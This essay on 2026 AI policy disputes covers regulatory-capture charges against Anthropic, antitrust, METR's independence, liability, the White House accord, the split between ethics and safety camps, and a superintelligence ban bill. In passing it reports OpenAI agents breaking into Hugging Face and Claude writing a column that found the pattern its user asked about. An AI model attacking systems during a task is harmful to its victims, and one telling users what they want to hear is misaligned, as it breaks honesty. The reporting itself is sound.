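Amodei also asked Congress to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, block remote access to data centres from China, and act against *distillation*, which means training a model on the output of a better one. He argued that a bigger lead over China would allow American companies to be more careful. This is a reasonable argument for someone who wants to slow down, but the measures would also hold back Anthropic's cheapest competitors, as would the export controls Anthropic already supported.

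### The charge of a cartel

Sacks answered the September essay with "go ahead". In his post of 13 September he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down without permission, because they had a duopoly at the frontier and said themselves that their lead was growing. He argued that they didn't need an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", an approval process that replaced product liability, or evaluators to police competitors who weren't at the frontier. He also thought they had good commercial reasons to slow down, because a serious cyberattack by one of their products would expose them to huge claims and customers prefer predictable agents.

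Sacks wrote that the companies would earn goodwill if they slowed down, but that demanding their preferred regulation first would be "just another bid for regulatory capture". Slowing down first is a useful test of whether a company will accept a disadvantage for its beliefs, but it proves less than he suggested, because a company that fears its competitors' models as well as its own would still want a law after slowing down.

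The American Conservative offers a motive for a cartel other than keeping out newcomers. Training each new generation of models is very expensive, and no company dares to stop while the others continue, but they could all spend less if they agreed to slow down. The magazine compares the plan to slow down with one that Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, promoted during the Great Depression, in which trade associations would have kept prices up with the government's help. The AI companies would save money, but buyers would lose something even if every company meant well, because the race has been giving them better models every few months.

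Holland & Knight explain that under American antitrust law, courts treat a bare agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal in itself, whatever the reason for it. A promise by AI companies to slow down together could count as such an agreement. They would face less legal risk if they jointly funded safety research while each set its own timetable.

In September Amodei wrote that the government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was very alarmed when companies sought regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Aidan Gomez of Cohere objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies". OpenAI did not think it needed a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic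 And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, as saying that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no antitrust exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. The government had already told companies in 2014 that they could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. But that policy doesn't settle whether competitors may agree on how fast to develop their products or when to release them. An exemption is therefore most necessary for this kind of agreement, which would also look the most like a cartel.

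A law that imposed the same speed limit on everyone would avoid the problem, because Congress would set the pace instead of the companies. The companies could still lobby over where to put the limit. Part 2 relies mainly on such legislation.

### Open-weight rivals and start-ups

Erickson thought the real target was Meta, whose open-weight models he put about four months behind the best closed ones. He wrote that this gap would close by itself "unless Washington keeps it open". Sacks argued almost the reverse, that the two leaders had room to slow down because their lead was widening. The two arguments are hard to reconcile, because Anthropic needs no help against Meta if the lead is growing. If the lead is shrinking, Anthropic would lose its position by slowing down alone, and would have a reason, good or bad, to want rules that apply to Meta too.

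The concern about open-weight models doesn't depend on how large the lead is. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, users can remove its safeguards, so a rule that permits release only when safeguards match capabilities could make it impossible to publish the most capable models. As an example of what might be lost, The American Conservative cites Hugging Face, which used an open-weight Chinese model called GLM to analyse the July attack after the safeguards on Anthropic's models got in the way.

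Erickson also predicted that if approval depended on a model's size, "Anthropic clears the threshold and startups do not". This seems backwards, because thresholds like those in California and New York exempt start-ups. The rule would reach a newcomer only once it had grown large enough to challenge the leaders. A long delay or a refusal would probably hurt that newcomer more than the cost of an audit would.

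At the end of the column, Erickson discloses that he asked Anthropic's own model, Claude, to put the evidence together. He says that Claude concluded it looked like a campaign for regulatory capture and wrote the column with only a few edits from him. Claude's involvement adds nothing to the case, since a chatbot often finds the pattern its user asks about, but it is a good reason to check the column's facts.

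### METR's ties to Anthropic

The evaluator Amodei named in September was METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their most advanced models. Sacks called it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". METR began as a team within an AI research centre, and its founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). In August it announced that it had raised $71 million in six months.

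Some of the alleged ties hold up better than others.

| Allegation | What METR and Anthropic have published |
|---|---|
| AI companies pay METR | METR says it has never accepted their money and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It does use a large amount of free access to their models. |
| Anthropic's investors fund METR | METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund for recommending grants. Erickson identifies this as the fund that directs Tallinn's giving. |
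| Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, funds METR | METR's list of donors doesn't name it, but the list is incomplete. |
| Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, led Anthropic's first investment round | Anthropic's 2021 announcement named Tallinn as the leader and Moskovitz as a participant. |

METR's rules exclude money from AI companies and their employees but not from people who have invested in those companies. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, Forbes estimated that Moskovitz and his wife had given a nonprofit a stake of up to 0.8% in Anthropic, which could have been worth over $7 billion. Moskovitz said that a foundation holds all the shares and that he gets no personal benefit. But the foundation will have more to give away if Anthropic does well. The same donors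 fund groups that want Anthropic to face stricter regulation, so it's hard to say which way their interests would push an evaluator.

Personal connections may matter more. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre where some of those employees also have desks. An accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also objects that METR has access only as long as Anthropic allows it.

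The political scientist Dave Karpf takes up the same weakness. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, work because the government sends them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the Anthropic staff beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there. If their pay matches, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. He expects the arrangement to be closer to the auditor Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron than to bank supervision.

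The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October address some of this. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in a company they evaluate. CNA reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six METR employees received laptops, office space and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. The six can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly object to those.

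Those terms are better than the ones the companies first wanted. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. METR also has stronger rights than the other evaluators. For example, SecureBio, which checks Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs permission to publish.

Anthropic has also brought in the consulting firm Accenture, which The American Conservative says will receive $1 billion over five years. If that figure is right, the payments would be less than 0.3% of Accenture's roughly $70 billion in annual revenue, too little for the whole firm to depend on. They could still matter a great deal to the Accenture AI business that does the evaluating.

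In its August investigation of the Hugging Face attack, METR described hundreds of OpenAI's agents taking part, a finding that a compliant auditor would be unlikely to report. But OpenAI is Anthropic's main competitor, so the investigation is weak evidence of how METR would treat Anthropic.

### Liability under existing law

Critics on the left also suspect the companies of self-interest, but while Sacks and Erickson fear strict rules that only large companies can meet, Timnit Gebru thinks the companies want to escape existing rules. In the October interview with Goodman on Democracy Now, she said they were marketing their products as "superintelligent" instead of discussing how faulty and unreliable those products were.

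The two descriptions could lead a court to different conclusions. If an agent is a defective product, its maker should answer for the damage, but if it is an alien mind that nobody fully controls, the damage starts to look like a natural disaster. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, made a related argument in a Truthout opinion piece on 28 September, writing that AI companies must not "launder responsibility for tools they created". Both would start from the liability that companies already have, as would Lina Khan, who led the FTC under Biden and said that existing laws contain no exemption for AI.

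Existing law has some force. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging inadequate safeguards. Karpf cites Khan's view that the FTC could also enforce the rules much more aggressively, which wouldn't require waiting for each victim to sue. But a lawsuit usually comes after the damage, and money wouldn't help after the kind of catastrophe Coxon described. Liability would be enough only if such a catastrophe is very unlikely or if the fear of smaller claims will prevent it.

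Part 2 concedes a good deal to these critics. Amodei wrote that regulation should not weaken liability, and that a company that followed the safety rules should still have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness. This also answers Sacks's complaint about an approval process that would replace product liability. The remaining dispute is over whether liability is sufficient on its own, and whether Anthropic will defend it when a bill reaches Congress.

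Sara Hooker, an AI researcher formerly at Google, co-founded and runs Adaption, a company that strict rules might hurt. She was less concerned with liability than with who sets the pace of AI development. She told NDTV that a group of large companies was assuming the right to "dictate the pace" while everyone else had to accept it, and she expected this to leave some people with much worse access to AI than others. She doesn't consider extinction a credible risk, and she recalled that Altman had once thought GPT-2, a very weak model by later standards, too dangerous to release.

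Her objection would matter even if the risk were large. An agreement among three chief executives gives nobody else a vote, even if its terms are wise. A law would give voters some say, although the companies would still know far more than legislators about what any limit on the pace of development meant in practice.

### Can one company slow down alone?

Sacks and Hooker asked why people who control the technology don't simply act on their fears. Amodei answers that a company can make its own models safer but not anyone else's. If Anthropic and OpenAI were both six months from a dangerous model and only Anthropic waited a year, the world would still face the danger in six months, and Anthropic would lose customers and influence while it waited. He raises the same objection about countries, writing that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

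This reply is valid but incomplete, because it doesn't explain why the two leading companies couldn't each slow down publicly, without an agreement, and watch what the other did. Antitrust law leaves a company free to choose its own timetable, and embedded evaluators could tell the public whether each company was keeping its word. The arrangement would be fragile, since either company could defect and a third might overtake them both, but Sacks is right that they could have tried it.

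OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down slightly. After the July attack, OpenAI paused some of its training and its work on its next model, according to Holland & Knight. InfoCom reports that Anthropic postponed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next advanced model from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted to protect the model's parameters better and improve alignment, and he ruled out a security incident. Dozens of technical employees had moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were due to follow.

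Anthropic also planned to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help improve later ones, less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to impose. The delay to pretraining, at least six weeks, is also short compared with the extra year or two he had said would greatly reduce the risk. Meanwhile, both companies kept selling better models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026).

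Anthropic also went ahead with its share sale on 19 November. Karpf believes that Amodei's worries are sincere but come second to his commercial ambitions, and he cites the sale as evidence. But a company that hoped to lead by example might also sell shares to fund that effort.

### What came of it by December

The White House gave its own response on 29 September, when Trump signed a one-page "Accord on Super Intelligence" with six technology executives representing Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos came to the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

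NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) sets out what the companies promised:

- controls to monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training as well as after release
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that managers fix problems

The accord has no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. It also has none of the speed limits Amodei had asked for. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised self-regulation.

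The accord comes close to what Gebru described. The companies received the president's approval in return for promises that nobody can enforce. It is a poor example of entry-barrier capture because it imposes no duties on newcomers. Calling it weakening capture would require evidence that the government would otherwise have passed a binding rule, which Trump had opposed from the start. In Part 2, Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that a single company breaking its promises could put the public at risk.

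Nobody obtained a broad antitrust exemption. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a much narrower one, which would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. It would not let companies agree to slow AI development. Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, reported that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill.

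OpenAI executives took different positions on regulation on 15 September. Its policy chief told reporters in Washington that the company would support legislation on catastrophic risks. In San Francisco, Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that AI companies would pace themselves safely without regulation, according to The Straits Times.

By early December Congress had not enacted any of Amodei's five rules. Axios reported that Sacks called the November plan regulatory capture too. People more worried about catastrophe than Sacks were also unhappy with the plan, and some lawmakers preferred an outright ban on superintelligence. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warned of "safety-washing or regulatory capture", in which companies continued to act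 dangerously with official approval. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes all three.

The same article contains the most damaging evidence against Anthropic in the dispute. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, liked Part 2 but pointed out that Anthropic had so far supported only one federal AI safety bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Part 2, published about a month later, calls for letting states go further in most areas and giving the government much broader power to block models.

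Bullock concluded that everything about Anthropic's lobbying fits a company wanting as little democratic oversight as possible. That is too sweeping, since Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and opposed the 2025 moratorium on state laws. But the October draft is hard to reconcile with Amodei's essays. The draft also points to capture that weakens rules, whereas Sacks and Erickson accuse Anthropic of wanting rules that are too strict.

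### What would separate sincere proposals from self-serving ones

Much of what Anthropic has done so far is compatible with either motive. A company that feared its own models would invite METR in, but so might one that wanted good publicity before selling shares. Only choices that a purely self-interested company would avoid help distinguish between the two motives.

Bullock proposes one such choice, in which somebody writes the strong federal bill that Part 2 describes and Anthropic then says publicly whether it supports it. The provisions its lobbyists ask legislators to remove would be even more revealing. Bullock says he would like to be wrong about them, and he will have been if they defend the power to block training and the states' freedom to pass stricter laws.

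Anthropic could also let a public agency assign its evaluators and pay them from a fund to which every frontier AI company contributes. Anthropic could then no longer pick friendly evaluators or end their access after a bad report, so a company that mainly wanted a flattering certificate would refuse.

The details of the speed limits would also show whom Anthropic wanted to slow down. A company worried about the danger would accept a waiting period that reduced its lead, and would limit any antitrust request to the few agreements that safety required. Insisting on the fixed level of ability that preserved its lead, and taking no interest in finding a safe way to publish open-weight models, would suggest that Anthropic was worried about Meta.

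Even these signs are imperfect, because a sincere executive may oppose a badly written bill and a cynical one may support a good bill that has no chance of passing. Actions that cost money immediately are harder to fake. Anthropic's next pretraining run is due in January, and if a competitor releases a stronger model before then, keeping to that date will cost Anthropic much more than announcing it did.

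## How the camps describe each other, and where they work together

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its first sentence cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, usually known as "Stochastic Parrots". Nine days later Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and the paper's other listed authors criticised the letter in a published statement.

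Gebru, Bender and their co-authors agreed with some of its recommendations, such as marking synthetic media so people can tell it from real media. But they thought hype about "powerful digital minds" overshadowed those ideas. They wanted regulators to focus on what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers and using people's data without permission.

This was only partly fair, since the letter also warned of propaganda and lost jobs, and asked for audits and liability. But the pause would have applied only to models stronger than GPT-4, so it would have done nothing for people already harmed by existing systems.

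Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, start from this quarrel. They describe two stereotypes, which they call Ethics and Alignment, and argue that few people match either. They also object to most of the usual labels. "Near-term" can make someone who works on discrimination sound short-sighted, and using "safety" only for extinction implies that biased policing software is safe for the people it targets. Because the topic was so sensitive, they withheld some of their references and did not name the people who helped them, so readers can't trace some of the harsher remarks they report.

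### Three manifestos

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text from each of three groups. For people who warn of existential risk, it uses *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. For accelerationists, it uses Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. For critical AI scholars, who largely correspond to the AI ethics camp, it uses the research philosophy of Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). The paper examines what each text says about the future, society, technology and people's power to change course.

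| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future | Superintelligence wipes out humanity unless governments stop it | Growth brings abundance | Technology serves marginalised communities, which can refuse it |
| Society | AI labs don't take the danger seriously, and everyone stands to lose | Entrepreneurs create progress and regulators obstruct it | Elites hold the power and should share it |
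| Technology | It could do great good, but people may lose control of it | It can solve any material problem | It is political, and sometimes nobody should build it |
| Who can change course | Governments acting together | Builders and free markets | Communities organising from below |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are deterministic, meaning that they present the future as largely fixed unless people adopt the remedy each one recommends. That stretches the word, since a doctor who says a patient will die without surgery is not a fatalist. MIRI, for example, asks for a global "off switch" because it thinks people could still use one. Oldenburg and Papyshev make a more useful observation when they note that each text leaves little room for other remedies.

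One text per group is also a small sample. MIRI is at the far end of the safety camp and holds very different views from Dario Amodei, who is building the technology and wants rules for it. DAIR's document is mostly about how researchers should work, for example by paying study participants, and was never meant to forecast what AI will do.

As an alternative, Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend that governments record the harm AI actually does, test policies on a small scale and revise them. They answer the objection that nobody can learn from a catastrophe that leaves no survivors by pointing out that nuclear regulators improved their rules after accidents. But they acknowledge that an AI catastrophe might allow no second chance, and they leave the question open. The safety camp and its critics disagree most on this question, so the middle way Oldenburg and Papyshev propose doesn't settle the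 dispute.

### What critics say about the safety camp

Bristow and colleagues report a complaint that people who worry about extinction are mostly white, wealthy men from elite universities. Bender has written that such people are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first".

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, turned this into a moral argument, quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She argues that AI already threatens low-wage workers, women, disabled people and others, and that waiting for a threat that also includes "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that the harm to everyone else doesn't matter until then.

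Whittaker's argument is a good reply to anyone who wants to postpone work on present harms. Geoffrey Hinton prompted it by saying that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. It is weaker against the fear of extinction itself, because extinction would kill the poor too, and someone trying to prevent it may not want to postpone work on present harms.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further in *The TESCREAL bundle*, a 2024 article in the journal First Monday. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of several of these movements hope to redesign human beings, settle space or create superintelligence. Gebru and Torres trace the movements to twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve the population by controlling who had children. They argue that this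 tradition inspired the race to build artificial general intelligence and that its followers use talk of safety to escape accountability.

At an event recorded in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the two explained how the acronym came about. Some people, such as Nick Bostrom, had ties to so many of the movements that listing every connection would have made the article unmanageable. Gebru said her own interest had mainly been in eugenics.

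Part of the history is sound, since Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But James Hughes and Eli Sennesh objected in 2023 that the acronym makes politically varied movements look like a conspiracy and leaves out their left-wing members. Other critics, whom Bristow and colleagues cite, say that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its supporters believe. Gebru and Torres accept that nobody knows how many AI developers hold the views the acronym covers.

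The acronym also covers people who want opposite things. Andreessen has called himself a "TESCREAList", and he wants to speed up the technology that MIRI wants to stop. The roots their ideas share in transhumanism don't help a legislator decide which of them is right. To judge a particular safety proposal, a legislator would do better to ask whether it depends on any of these beliefs, and many proposals don't. A rule that companies must report serious accidents, for example, can be justified without them.

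### "Doomers"

The safety camp's opponents on the right call its members "AI doomers". Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* describes this as a derisive label, often used for effective altruists. In September 2026 a Defense Department post called for "Americanism, not effective altruism". According to Dawn (2026), prominent people in Silicon Valley and the White House call the Future of Life Institute's work "doomerism" and say it would help China win the AI race.

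Some critics on the left use the label too. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con*, treat "boosters" and "doomers" as two sides of the same hype. *Prospect* also says that both groups proclaim the technology's awesome power.

Boosters and doomers share that belief, but it leads them to opposite policies. The word "doomer" also hides large differences within the safety camp, since it covers both Hinton, who considers extinction a serious possibility, and people at MIRI who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone.

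Politicians who share some of the camp's fears avoid the label "doomer". "We're not doomers," Steve Bannon, once an adviser to Trump, told an audience that month. Senator Bernie Sanders was less defensive when reporters asked about alarmism. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he said he would rather be an alarmist than "a father or grandfather who is asleep at the wheel".

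### What the safety camp says about its critics

The safety camp mainly complains that ethics critics underrate what AI can do. Bristow and colleagues mention that some critics called large language models "spicy autocorrect", and that the safety camp replied that worrying only about biased algorithms is like rearranging deckchairs on the Titanic. The safety camp also objects that critics call its worries a fetish or a religion instead of answering them.

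The journalist Casey Newton divided AI critics into those who think "AI is fake and sucks" and those who think "AI is real and dangerous". Stiefel, in *Weighing in on AI Hype and Risk*, calls this division reductive and says Gary Marcus and others rightly accused Newton of attacking a straw man. Marcus is a counterexample, as he has long described AI as both unreliable and dangerous, and he signed the 2023 pause letter.

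In December 2025, the journalist Kelsey Piper made a related charge in *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress*, writing that AI wasn't going away or even slowing down. "Cope" is slang for a comforting belief that helps someone avoid an unpleasant truth.

The safety camp has mostly been right about this. "Spicy autocorrect" is a poor description of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Critics who based their case on AI being useless now have a weak one.

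In an interview with The Markup, Gebru said that people should describe whatever capabilities models have. She objected to calling the models intelligent because such language lets companies "relinquish their responsibility to build safe systems". Neither that objection nor most of the harms that concern her depend on how good the models are, and some of the harms get worse as the technology improves. For example, more accurate facial recognition makes it easier for a government to track protesters.

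Critics have some difficulty explaining how AI can be both useless and a threat to jobs. They usually answer that an employer may replace workers with a bad system because it is cheap. That happens, but a bad system would probably threaten far fewer jobs than one that worked.

### An alignment researcher who left Google

After Gebru gave an interview to WIRED in September 2026, Piper and Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, both replied to her publicly. Turner's career is a useful test of how each camp describes the other. Critics stereotype alignment researchers as caring about hypothetical superintelligence and overlooking what AI companies are doing now.

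In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner describes the campaign he ran as a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Officers of the Department of Homeland Security killed at least two people in January 2026, and Turner thought it was wrong for Google to sell cloud services to the parts of the department involved. His campaign against those sales grew into an attempt to stop Google from signing a Pentagon contract that placed no limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

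DeepMind had publicly pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and Google's principles ruled out AI for weapons until February 2025. Turner wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms and ways to enforce them, and sent it to Demis Hassabis, who passed it on to senior policy staff. He never heard back from them. He also wanted Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to threaten to resign. Google signed the contract anyway, and Turner left on 9 June without another job.

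Some people in the safety camp have faced serious consequences over harms that don't involve superintelligence. Anthropic, the company critics most often accuse of exploiting fears of extinction, refused the Pentagon's terms and suffered for it. The ethics camp is also concerned about autonomous weapons and surveillance, and Gebru had similarly left Google in 2020 after a dispute over "Stochastic Parrots".

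But Turner's account also supports one of the ethics camp's complaints. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had signed a call for limits on AI that named autonomous weapons, but Turner says they kept silent in public when upholding those limits meant opposing the American government. He also says that Stuart Russell, for whom he used to work, agreed on stage to seek a statement from an AI safety association, and that the statement never appeared. Turner is only one witness, and he was angry with the people he describes. He admits he is guessing when he says Dean did not threaten to resign.

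People on each side can correct these portraits by speaking up for an opponent. Bristow and colleagues call someone who does this a "surprising validator". Marcus did it for Jacob Coxon in September, although he rejects Coxon's prediction that AI could kill everyone by 2030. Marcus pointed out that Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI before joining Anthropic. Prospect left out that experience when it called Coxon "a junior researcher", as did Erick Erickson when he emphasized Coxon's four months at Anthropic.

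### Do researchers form two camps?

News outlets often present the dispute as a two-sided debate, which leaves out anyone who agrees with parts of both sides. After Coxon's resignation, for instance, the news site Zeteo published a warning by Nate Soares and then a sceptical reply by Marx, *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*.

The best evidence that there are two camps is who works with whom. In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller analysed 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 major conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations were within one field. About 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two fields, so contact between them depends on a few people.

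How striking the 80% is depends on the relative sizes of the two fields. If they were equally large and researchers chose co-authors at random, about 50% of collaborations would stay within a field. If one were four times as large as the other, 68% would, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The actual figure is higher in both cases.

Working separately doesn't necessarily mean the two groups are hostile, since heart surgeons and dentists rarely write papers together either. The study also sorted papers into two fields before counting the links, so it can show how far apart safety and ethics are but not whether two is the right number of groups. Looking at major AI conferences also misses a good deal of ethics research, which appears in law and social science journals.

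Surveys of what researchers believe show much more overlap. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences:

- 86% thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.
- 71% said the same about AI making economic inequality worse.
- Between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more.

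At least 24% of researchers must hold both views, since 86% and 38%, the lowest figure for extinction, add up to 124%. This assumes that the people who answered each question were typical of the whole. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and AI has changed a great deal since 2023, so the exact numbers matter less than the overlap.

A smaller survey of 111 experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, did find two clusters. One saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. But 78% of all the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The clusters also differ from the ethics and safety camps, because someone can see AI as a controllable tool and have no interest in discrimination.

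Bristow and colleagues also think that the main factual disagreement between the stereotypes is about systems that escape human control. They add that the two sides disagree about responsibility, with the ethics side thinking that developers can choose what they build and the alignment side putting more weight on competition and geopolitics, which no single developer controls. This helps explain why Amodei's argument that Anthropic can't usefully slow down alone sounds like an excuse to people who think developers have a free choice.

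Some people on the ethics side would be willing to cooperate if the safety camp admitted that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real. Where that is true, it should be easy to concede, because it concerns only the effect of the warnings and doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith.

### AI as a normal technology

Texas Public Radio's guide lists at least six factions. One rejects both the accelerationists' hopes and the safety camp's fears, and takes its name from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

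They class electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They argue that a new method changes society only after companies have turned it into products and people have reorganised their work around them. This takes decades, partly because hospitals, banks and other organisations can't hand over important decisions to a system until they have good reason to trust it. That would leave time to find and correct many failures.

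Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make society more resilient, for example by improving cyberdefences and monitoring how people use AI. They oppose limiting powerful models to a few approved companies, because that would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of those companies failed. They share the ethics camp's concern about discrimination and labour, but also take accidents and misuse seriously. Unlike many accelerationists, they see a place for regulation.

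In November 2025 they published a list of points on which they agreed with Daniel Kokotajlo and other *AI 2027* authors, whose scenario has superintelligence arriving within a few years. Both sides thought that nobody had solved alignment, that AI systems should not control critical infrastructure, and that companies should be more open about their models. They also agreed that if a system that could do almost everything people can do arrived soon, AI would no longer be a normal technology.

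So they disagree mainly about a forecast, which evidence can change. Rapid progress in AI's abilities during 2026 favours Kokotajlo. It weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less than it seems to, because that argument depends more on how quickly organisations adopt AI than on how quickly AI improves. But rapid progress does weaken their argument if an AI system can cause serious harm before anyone has chosen to rely on it, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

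### The Pro-Human Assembly

By 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, was working with a much wider group. In January it brought together faith groups, trade unions, conservative media figures and progressive organisations in New Orleans, where they drew up shared principles. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) announced the result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), in March. The declaration's signatories include Bengio, Bannon, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division.

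The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) warns of a "race to replace" people in their jobs and relationships. It mentions privacy, civil liberties and childhood as well as national security. Sharing4Good's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* reproduces some of the principles. They call for independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that people may not be able to control, and for companies to be honest about what their systems can and can't do. They also reject "industry self-regulation" and AI monopolies.

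Gebru and Bender have made several of these demands for years, and the 2023 pause letter included much less about corporate power. The principles oppose both monopolies and self-regulation, so on paper they also guard against both forms of capture, but they don't explain how to write a rule that avoids both.

On 15 September almost 300 people attended the institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other. Religious leaders and the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt also took part. The institute is best known for warning about extinction, but the participants included parents with a more immediate complaint, whose children had died by suicide after talking to AI chatbots.

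This may have been partly tactical, because messages about children and jobs persuade voters much better than messages about extinction. The parents still got a hearing in Washington. But a coalition like this also has to decide which law to press for first, and a ban on superintelligence would not have protected these parents' children from an ordinary chatbot.

| | Sanders | Bannon |
|---|---|---|
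| Pace of development | Pause advanced AI until safety rules exist | Slow it down |
| Superintelligence | Ban it permanently | Signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| China | Negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI | Cut China off from American AI and send Chinese nationals home from the labs |

The most serious of these disagreements is over China. A treaty would require the US and China to cooperate and probably to inspect each other's data centres, which would be difficult if one had just expelled the other's researchers. Gebru would object to Bannon's approach for another reason. In a CNN interview reported in Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she said that discussing AI mainly as a matter of national security doesn't help society and pushes problems like discrimination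 into the background.

Conservatives also disagree among themselves about regulation. In The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a conservative shared Sanders's fears about jobs, privacy and the power of technology companies. But as a supporter of limited government, he was reluctant to call for new rules and worried that they might impose political views on AI systems.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

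Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, presented their bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. The department would monitor advanced models, oversee the removal of dangerous abilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A person who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could be dissolved.

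Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence combines the safety camp's central demand with the left's distrust of large companies. Some employees of those companies support it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz said that the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

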